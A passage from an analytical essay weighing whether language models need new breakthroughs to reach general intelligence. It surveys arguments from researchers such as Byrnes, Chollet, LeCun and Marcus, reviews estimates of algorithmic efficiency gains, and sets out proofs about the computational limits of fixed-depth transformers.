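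The cortex shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Benjamin Todd used the same fact about human learning to argue for optimism. Readers also questioned how different language models are from the cortex. One cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who holds that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

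Another objection is that if a far better method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare for profitable technologies, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had solved despite a $1 million prize. He expects language models to help find the new paradigm only as a software library or a search engine would, though they might discover it themselves.

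Byrnes declined in that essay to argue that language models would fall short, but in 2026 he made the argument with a thought experiment. Suppose developers remove linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, from a model's training data. They then put a linear algebra textbook into the trained model's context, the text it can read while answering, and ask hard questions that go beyond the book. Byrnes is confident that the model would fail, because its parameters no longer change. At every new word, it must make sense of the textbook from scratch in one pass through a fixed number of layers, yet a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first absorbing matrices. The model can write notes to itself, but it would not understand those either. A human student would also be lost on the first day, but a few weeks of study would change her brain.

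One commenter replied that the notes need not be gibberish. A model that has worked out what a matrix is could write an explanation suited to how it reads, and further training could reward explanations that later prove useful. He added that AI research may not require so many layers of concepts, since the field already has well-developed ones. A reader who had long shared Byrnes's opinion of context admitted that relying on it had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards thinking that slightly cleverer retraining on a model's own reasoning would be enough. Nobody has run the experiment, although a small version looks feasible. If it succeeded, it would refute Byrnes more clearly than any benchmark result.

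Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a related case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski. He asks whether a mind can gain ideas "originarily", by coming up with them instead of copying them. He says a child mostly works out for herself what a chair is before attaching the word, while language models take their concepts from the data. He grants that they perform more and more tasks, but asks what justifies inferring that they will go on to tasks that need new ideas. He thinks a mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search, and that people have found few of them so far.

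Demski has seen the same problem. He found a language model excellent as an interactive textbook on category theory, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory in a slightly unusual way. Still, he thinks developers have already twice raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only imitates text can at best match what people write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognize as good, and reasoning training raises it again, to whatever a computer can check. He also cites a modest example of a model getting an idea that was not in its data. Researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unknown Python function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code.

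Someone listening to an earlier debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen compared Demski's method to whack-a-mole. Demski could propose a fix for each weakness that Benson-Tilsen named, but should expect others that nobody had named yet. Demski replied that developers can fail as often as they like and try again. I find no flaw in that reply as far as it goes, but we still don't know how many weaknesses remain, so we can't tell when developers will have fixed them all.

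### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, the creator of the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By that standard, a model can pass more and more tests without becoming more intelligent, if each new skill takes as many examples as the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the point in 2025 with an imagined saxophone lesson. A student plays until her first mistake, then the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would ever be good enough. Patel thinks people have to train a language model for a job this way, because it doesn't learn from practice as an employee does.

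The ability missing from his example is called continual learning. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines it as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that a typical language model starts a second conversation with no memory of the first.

Self-driving cars get far more driving practice than people do. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, the reporter recalls needing 50 supervised hours of driving before getting a licence. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles, and billions more in simulation. If the reporter averaged 30 miles an hour, the robotaxis have had over 100,000 times as much practice on real roads alone. But this comparison overstates the human advantage, because a teenager arrives at the first lesson with well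 over a decade of seeing and moving, and with whatever evolution has built in. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist quoted in the article, suggests that people may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in a human world.

This version of the breakthrough view is the easiest to measure, and there is some evidence against it. Demski changed his mind after reading about BabyLM, a challenge to train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes through the data, entrants brought transformers up to about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on far more text. The breakthrough view discounts modest improvements like these. But GPT-2 was not very good at reasoning, so the result shows that such improvements can help models learn language from less text, and leaves open whether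 they do the same for reasoning.

Chollet gave up his low opinion of the models when OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC in December 2024, accepting that it could adapt to new tasks. He kept his theory of progress, because he considered o3 a real breakthrough rather than an incremental improvement. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine neural networks with a search over programs.

### Predicting words instead of modelling the world

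Yann LeCun wants to replace language models altogether. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that making them bigger would not be enough to match human intelligence. His alternative, JEPA (the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into a more abstract description, ignoring details that don't matter, and predicts how that description will change instead of predicting the next word or pixel. Such a system could try out an action in its internal model before taking it. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to the Transformer article, and has no plans yet for revenue.

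LeCun's theory predicts that language models will stay unreliable at long plans because they lack a good model of cause and effect. The theory would be in doubt if a model trained mainly on text planned well in unfamiliar physical situations. Studies of the internal workings of such models have found evidence for and against his view. Researchers trained a small GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and it learned to represent the board internally, though it had never been shown one. Another group trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. The directions were nearly flawless, but the map the researchers recovered from the models contained impossible routes. A model can evidently predict very well with a bad picture of the world, as LeCun would expect, but the Othello result shows that a model can also form a better one by learning to predict.

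Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly thirty years that neural networks handle cases like those they trained on but fail when the cases change, a problem known as distribution shift. For instance, a network that learned addition from three-digit numbers might fail on ten-digit ones. Feedbagel's *Recent Evidence Challenges LLMs as Path to Artificial General Intelligence* quotes a 2025 essay in which Marcus cites work at Apple as proof that reasoning models "still can't solve distribution shift". The Apple researchers had found that such models broke down on larger versions of simple puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi. Marcus favours neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols. He thinks more training only makes the failures begin further from the training data. Steady success on problems far from that data would prove him wrong.

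Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, runs a neurosymbolic company called Unreasonable Labs. He compares a language model to a net that developers can weave more and more densely, though some small holes always remain. His company reports that its system, asked for a printable sheet that was strong, flexible and light, designed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. The Transformer reporter and an editor then gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model, and got a similar design. Scientists had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so neither system needed a new idea. This shows how hard it is to prove that one kind of AI can invent and another can't.

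### Research after scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, says that an age of research ran from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling followed from 2020 to 2025, and now it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His view carries some weight because he did as much as anyone to prove the value of scale. It implies that adding compute to the old recipe will bring smaller and smaller gains, so large gains from repeating that recipe would refute it. But a believer in the cumulative view can also agree that progress now depends on research. Sutskever's account doesn't settle whether that research has to produce one great idea or many small ones, which is where the two sides differ.

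Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. Many academics were more doubtful. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

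The survey question asked about scaling up current approaches, but people often quote the answer as if it were about progress in general. A respondent who expected a long series of modest improvements to produce AGI could consistently have answered "very unlikely", because improved approaches are no longer the current ones. The survey is good evidence that researchers in early 2025 doubted that scale alone would be enough. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* is also about scale. It argues that keeping up the trend in reinforcement learning would take a million new data centres, for a gain that users might not notice. Such costs give developers a reason to look for cheaper methods, which the cumulative view expects them to find. Even if AI does need a new paradigm, it could come soon, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*.

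### Whether anyone can test for the missing ability

Critics of the breakthrough view complain that its defenders never say clearly what is missing. When defenders have been precise, they have often been wrong. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* recalls that as late as 2020, some researchers argued that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Vaguer claims are harder to disprove. In an earlier discussion, Benson-Tilsen said he would not care if someone showed him a language model making an analogy, at least without more context. He was interested in a kind of understanding that he grasped "at most pre-theoretically". A reader of Ruthenis's post objected that the evidence Ruthenis would accept as refutation amounted to AGI itself, so he could change his mind only when it was too late to matter.

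Any theory that attributes a model's success to its training data is also hard to test, because outsiders rarely know what the data contains. If a model solves a problem that looks new, a skeptic can always suppose that the data included something similar, and as long as nobody can check, no success can refute the theory.

I don't think this makes the breakthrough view empty. An ability can be real before anyone can define it, and Benson-Tilsen did give one example, saying it would have astonished him if geometers had first learned one of their usual definitions of curvature from a language model. Mathematicians could recognize such an achievement even if no computer could score it.

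One of Ruthenis's critics challenged others to build a test that AI won't master until someone makes the crucial discovery. He said people keep trying and AI keeps mastering the tests. Another reader replied that AI masters them because people build tests that a computer can mark, and developers can train models on anything a computer can mark. A METR researcher agreed that this was a serious limitation of his work. The same reader proposed some harder tests. Models could play newly invented games against ordinary people, find and complete jobs on a freelance site, or enrol at a remote university. A model that graduated without help would have spent years learning unfamiliar material and building on it, and the critics wouldn't need to agree beforehand on what earlier models had been missing.

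## Whether many small gains or a few large ones made models more efficient

If only rare ideas matter, a few of them should account for most of the fall in the compute needed to train models, but if small improvements add up, the fall should be spread across many changes. Ho and colleagues estimated the total reduction by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000, or 2.83× a year. However, this kind of fit can't identify which changes produced the reduction.

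Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total efficiency gain by measuring individual innovations. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, measured how much each one improved efficiency, and extrapolated the results to 2023 training budgets. They estimated a combined gain of 3,360×, most of which comes from two changes.

### Removing one component at a time

The researchers started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older version, and retuned the learning rate. Then they measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss every version could reach.

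| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before attention instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| One learning-rate schedule instead of another | under 1.05× |

RMSNorm and LayerNorm are two ways of normalizing, which means rescaling the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. AdamW chooses a separate update size for each parameter, whereas stochastic gradient descent uses one size for all. SwiGLU and GeLU are functions inside the small network that processes each position. Each of these changes improves efficiency by less than 2×.

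Multiplying the figures for separate changes also overstates their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that combined the older normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 3.55× efficiency advantage for the modern version, but they measured only 1.33×. For the modern transformer over an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so nearly all of the shortfall seems to come from the four refinements rather than the switch to the transformer.

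Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there than in the original Model T, because the rest of the car doesn't suit it. Anyone who used that test to judge how much engines have improved would overestimate the improvement.

This matters because Amodei's way of adding up progress largely assumes that gains are independent. Ten independent gains of 1.2× should combine to 6.2×. If interactions reduced them as much as they reduced these four refinements, they would combine to only 1.5×. The size of this reduction is uncertain. The 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues compared individual training runs, which seems to be how they measured the single components, the four refinements together gave 2.7×. With that smaller reduction, the ten gains would combine to about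 4.2×.

### Gains that grow with the budget

Including outside estimates for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×), the programs that split text into tokens, raises the total at this small scale to about 76×. The estimate from Ho and colleagues is still 290 times larger. One possible explanation is that some improvements help larger models more.

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, retro transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each family they fitted a curve to the best loss L that a given amount of compute C could buy:

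L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss. A larger α means a steeper curve, and they found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Since the LSTM's curve is shallower, it falls further behind as compute budgets grow. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to get within 3.4 of the irreducible loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage roughly doubles each time compute increases tenfold. At 2017 budgets, the advantage is about 77×, not far from the 60× that Ho and colleagues had attributed to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

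The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the later refinements are worth about the same at any size. That may be a little hasty. If the difference between the exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, is real, those refinements would become nearly twice as valuable over six orders of magnitude of compute, though still worth far less than the transformer itself.

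The other improvement that grew with scale was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into size, so that with ten times the compute, the model would grow 5.4× and the data only 1.9×. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2× each. The earlier advice was wrong partly because it was based on small models, for which the two rules give similar results. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the better balance improved efficiency 3.7× at 2023 levels of compute and would improve it 8× at ten times that compute.

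### How two changes make up 88% of the total

At 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations for a notable model, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and data | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

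The rows don't quite give the totals because of rounding. Since gains multiply, we can measure each row's share of the 3,360× gain by counting doublings, which add up (this is equivalent to taking logarithms). The first two rows contribute 88% of the doublings. Mixture of experts accounts for most of the third row, leaving about 1.3× for all the small refinements in the ablation experiments.

The gains from architecture and training recipes look very uneven, which is largely consistent with the breakthrough view. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refining old ones. Yet one of the two large gains came from correcting a mistake, which hardly counts as a rare new idea. And the transformer's gain grew from about 77× to 352× mainly because developers spent more on training, which required no further invention.

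This gives forecasters a reason to distrust smooth trends. If an old invention improves efficiency more as budgets grow, steadily rising spending will produce steady "algorithmic progress" even in years without a new idea. Developers who can't increase their spending miss most of that progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have improved efficiency only about 20×, less than the 32× expected from better chips under Moore's law.

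### Progress depends on the point of comparison

Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes nothing but its size. The models' efficiency compared with LSTMs would rise by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with size. After five years, that would look like 11-fold progress. But the models would stay 2× more efficient than ordinary "dense" transformers, which run the whole network for every token, so progress measured against those would be 0% a year.

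Both measurements are correct. Gundlach and colleagues call this reference dependence, and it means that someone could keep measuring rapid progress since the LSTM even if today's methods didn't improve.

Steven Byrnes suspects that the estimate from Ho and colleagues is largely an effect of this kind. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he imagines a world in which researchers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold by 2025, the method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms even though they had not changed. One reader replied that Ho and colleagues had data on models of many sizes from each period, so their fit should have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. That is right in principle, but the reader added that compute and date are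 so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy.

Measuring gains against more recent methods removes most of the problem. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and another in 2026 with three times as many. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3× more efficient. But if the company tries the 2026 methods with 10²⁵ operations, the gain is only 2.5×. The rest of the apparent gain came from using more computation. Davidson guesses that AI companies already compare their methods with recent ones, and that old inventions therefore inflate their internal figures only slightly.

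### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The most obvious weakness is the small scale of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors, then extended the curves by four or five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in slope become very large errors in the total. When they varied the gap between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's by 25% in either direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the original 22,000×, so 3,360× can't be used to show that the older estimate was too high. But the two large changes accounted for most of the total throughout the range.

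Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, discussed an earlier version of this work in Epoch AI's newsletter. He described it as "heroically extrapolating", but he thought it gave considerable support to the idea that gains depend on scale. He also pointed out that this dependence might itself change with scale, so a trend measured on small models may not hold for larger ones.

The LSTM is another weak point, because Gundlach and colleagues gave it a single layer at every size, while their transformers grew deeper as they grew wider. They chose one layer because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size they tried, but nobody knows whether that would hold for an LSTM a thousand times larger. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve and lower the 352× figure.

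On the other hand, the experiment may understate the transformer's advantage because it trained the models on passages of only 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. A good LSTM can retain information over longer passages than that, and the transformer's ability to connect distant words would matter more in long documents.

The study also stops in 2023 and covers few of the improvements known by then. One reader of Byrnes's post listed many techniques from recent Chinese models that the study leaves out, including an optimizer called Muon, which the reader credited with a gain of about 2×. Another reader, who had worked on the study, replied that these techniques fell outside the period it set out to explain. Even within that period, 3,360× falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, and many small improvements or better data might fill the gap.

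Because the table counts only compute, it also gives almost no credit to refinements that save very little of it but keep training stable, so that a large run doesn't fail halfway. Gundlach and colleagues had trouble of this kind with stochastic gradient descent, finding it nearly impossible to scale a transformer once it processed more than 128 passages at a time. An improvement that makes larger training runs possible may matter a great deal, since the transformer's own advantage depends on large amounts of compute.

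The target of 22,000× is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. But companies with large budgets usually have better methods as well, so a statistical fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill raised this criticism in 2025, and Ho called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". According to Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for it might reduce the estimate about tenfold, to roughly 2,200×. Ho suggests a larger correction, in which growth could be as much as nine times slower. If that means each doubling took nine times as long, the whole gain over eleven years would be only about 3×.

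### Better data

Ho's current best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. His estimate includes training after pretraining. At 10× a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds it hard to believe that changes in design explain a gain that large, because the two models don't look that different, and he suspects that much of it came from data.

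Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is an example of a large gain. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. But someone must first train the larger model, so distillation can't explain progress at the frontier in the same way.

An experiment published in September 2026 separated the effects of data from those of model design for the years 2019 to 2025. Researchers took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year, then trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The text collections ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked to by Reddit users to a far larger set filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn. Each model's score was its average over ten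 fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

Newer data gave a gain of 12.0×, or about 1.51× a year, and newer recipes gave 3.7×, or about 1.24× a year. The recipe figure fits well with the ablation experiments, given how small the models were. The data figure suggests that the largest source of progress in these years was newer data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

The gains from data also came fairly gradually, as people learned to gather and filter text better, which is closer to the cumulative view. But the gains from data and design did not multiply in full. Gains of 12.0× and 3.7× should combine to 44×, but the experiment found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. That is about a third of the predicted gain, a shortfall much like the one among the transformer's refinements. This result is hard to reconcile with a separate analysis of the test scores,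 which found little interaction between data and design. Noise in the scores may be part of the reason.

Better data may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity, and every useless page takes up some of it. A large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training text. The choice of tests probably also made the filtered data look better. Most of these collections draw on the same web archive, so the gains from better selection will eventually run out unless developers find or generate new text.

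### Byrnes's five categories and the nanochat check

Byrnes tried to fit all of this together by sorting improvements into five categories:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm. He thinks these amount to the transformer, the better balance of size and data, and probably less than 10× from everything since 2018, or about 30% a year.
2. Techniques for handling longer texts. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
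3. Engineering that makes a program run faster on particular chips.
4. Better data, including distillation.
5. Changes that he doesn't count as efficiency at all, such as reasoning training.

Byrnes argues that the third category can't keep growing exponentially, because a chip can't use more than 100% of its capacity and a number can't take up less than one bit. Much of this engineering only prevents or reverses losses. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then get back to 60%, that is a 1.5× gain, but anyone who also counts the extra chips in full will count that gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of about 4× a year includes a good deal of this double counting. Published figures support his main point. Large training runs used 30% of their chips' capacity in 2019,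 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024.

Byrnes's dispute with Amodei is partly about what Amodei meant. Byrnes reads him as implying a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, and does not believe it. But as a reader pointed out, Amodei gave 4× only as a guess about the current rate. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

To check his categories, Byrnes used nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

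| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Learning algorithm | 5× |
| Engineering | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |
| Total | 600× |

Only the 600× total is a measurement. Byrnes chose the other factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, so they show that his account is possible but can't confirm it. Without the cheaper hardware, the gain is 100× in seven years, or about 1.9× a year, including gains from data and engineering. That is well below 4× a year. However, GPT-2 is a small model, so the figure would leave out any gains that appear only at scale.

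Another case shows how hard it can be to tell where a gain came from. DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 matched two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense test, with about a tenth of the compute. A reader offered this as evidence of unpublished improvements. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books, which could also explain the result.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

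The best evidence that small improvements add up comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in May 2024. Entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on a fixed dataset as quickly as possible. According to Skarupke, they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two, a speedup of more than 22×.

Each entrant builds on the previous record, so the total gain can be measured without assuming that the individual gains are independent. A new trick that only duplicates the effect of an old one doesn't produce a faster time. Because the dataset is fixed, better data can't explain the gains. The records therefore show that a long series of mostly modest changes can speed up the training of one small model more than twentyfold over about two years.

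This gain is much larger than the ablation experiments found for the years after 2017, but the two measure different things. The speedrun is scored in minutes, so entrants can improve their results by using their chips better. One entry gained 9% by installing a newer version of the software library PyTorch. Entrants can also tailor everything to one model size and one target, and the original 45-minute program may have had plenty of room for improvement.

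The pace has slowed as well. A commenter on Byrnes's post quoted a summary, written by Google's Gemini, of a statistical analysis of the records. According to the summary, training time fell as a power of the number of records so far, with an exponent of 0.80 at first and 0.53 after about the twelfth record. On those figures, the fifth record would typically have cut the time by about 16%, and the thirtieth by a little under 2%. Amodei's arithmetic relies on companies continuing to find gains of similar size. The small gains in this contest did add up, but they shrank and became harder to find. That would be expected in a contest with a fixed target, whereas developers outside it can move on to larger models and new data.

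### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The December 2025 study *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put software progress at about 6× a year. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the estimate ranges from 2× to 50× a year depending on the family of models, and a simpler statistical method gives 20×. Because the study uses test scores, its estimate can reflect gains from better data and from some of the training after pretraining, which measurements of loss tend to miss.

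Models may have started improving faster in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its base models on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. A breakthrough could have caused the change, but so could larger training runs or better data about code. Whatever the cause, a forecast that extended the 2022–2025 trend would have been badly wrong by the middle of 2026.

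*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the small company Magic, also reports a large gain. It describes a training recipe that matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic attributes this to "compounding" improvements in efficiency over time, which fits the cumulative view of progress. The fiftyfold gain is much larger than what the refinements of 2017 to 2023 seem to have achieved.

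Kaplan made the strongest recent claim in December 2026, when he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Part of his evidence is that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Someone replied there that the very strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

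How much this supports the cumulative view depends on what counts as algorithmic. If the term covers everything except compute, it includes better data and reinforcement learning as well as architecture, and the claim is compatible with nearly every breakdown above. Kaplan's examples suggest reinforcement learning is a large part of it. A company could make rapid algorithmic progress in this broad sense while its architecture hardly changed, or after a single major change in how it trains models. Epoch AI has estimated that the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to roughly a 10× increase in pretraining compute.

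### Efficiency is not reasoning

Most of these figures describe how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, and some describe models that could not reason at all. A loss of 5.3, the level used in the ablation experiments, leaves a model as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, and such a model can barely write a sentence. Normalization and position encoding may matter more or less once a model has to follow an argument, but an experiment at this level can't measure that difference.

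Efficiency also varies with the kind of text. On code, Magic's recipe is 48 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 47 times as efficient as that of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia. On worked mathematics problems, it is 127 times as efficient as DeepSeek's and 15 times as efficient as Nemotron's. The two rivals are thus nearly equal on code but very unequal on text that involves reasoning. Even the mathematics figures are based on how well a model predicts the text, not on whether it can solve the problems.

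Kaplan's data shows that pretraining loss can be a poor measure of ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The mismatch was greater at OpenAI, where GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. An estimate of progress based on pretraining loss would have shown almost no improvement across the three Claude models and ranked the two OpenAI models in the wrong order.

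## What a transformer can and cannot compute

A model's loss or test score depends on both its architecture and how well it was trained. If no setting of its parameters would let a transformer carry out a long chain of dependent steps, better training would eventually reach a limit. Computer scientists look for such limits by proving what a network could compute with ideal parameters.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

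Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists n swaps. The task is to give the final order of the cups for any n. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first and third cups gives CBADE. Swapping the third and fifth then gives CBEDA, and swapping the second and fourth gives CDEBA.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses nearly the same puzzle because many practical tasks contain it. The paper proves that anyone who can follow a chess game from the start and end squares of each move can also solve the puzzle. Two other such tasks are following a program that swaps the values of its variables and following a story in which five people trade coins.

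When a transformer answers immediately, it passes the text through each layer once. It processes all positions in parallel within a layer, but no position can use another's result from that layer until the next one. A model with 32 layers therefore performs about 32 rounds of serial computation, whether the text lists ten swaps or ten thousand.

The network can still handle more than 32 swaps, because it can merge each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds of merging are enough for about 1,000 swaps, and twenty for about a million. But the number of rounds still grows with n, while the number of layers is fixed.

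Some problems have a shortcut that avoids this growth. If a text lists flips of a light switch, the final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a network can count them all at once. With cups, the order of the moves matters, but for up to four cups a network can still break the problem into a few stages of counting. Mathematicians know that this method fails with five cups.

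### The limit on a single pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a shallow circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, and that the circuit needs no extra depth for longer texts. Stated formally, a transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in the class logspace-uniform TC⁰. The terms mean the following:

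- A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.
- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1.
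- Logarithmic precision means that each number inside the transformer has at most c·log n bits, for some constant c.
- "Logspace-uniform" means that one program, using very little memory, can print the right circuit for any n. This stops anyone from hiding answers in the design of the circuits.

The precision assumption is fairly realistic. Eleven bits can number every position in a text of 2,048 tokens, which was GPT-3's limit, and real models use 16 or 32 bits. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which would let a single number store an entire book. If the number of bits doesn't grow with the length of the text, transformers can compute even less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that such a transformer can't solve anything outside AC⁰, a class without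 threshold gates. On long enough texts, it couldn't tell whether the light switch ended up on or off.

The limit is proved, but nobody has proved that the five-cup problem lies beyond it. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows with log n. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer of fixed depth can track five cups through every list of swaps in one pass. Nearly all experts believe the classes are different, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of n.

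*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves, under the same conjecture, that transformers with an idealized form of attention can solve exactly those tracking problems that break down into stages of counting and overwriting. Such transformers could track four cups through any number of swaps, but not five cups.

In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence if the text is long enough compared with the model's size. They measure size as the number of attention heads times the width times the bits of precision. But for a model with two layers, the theorem applies only when the length of the text is at least that product raised to the 256th power.

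Merrill and Sabharwal's limit also concerns very long inputs, and it rules out only perfect solutions. A transformer could get every short list of swaps right without violating it.

### How many layers are enough

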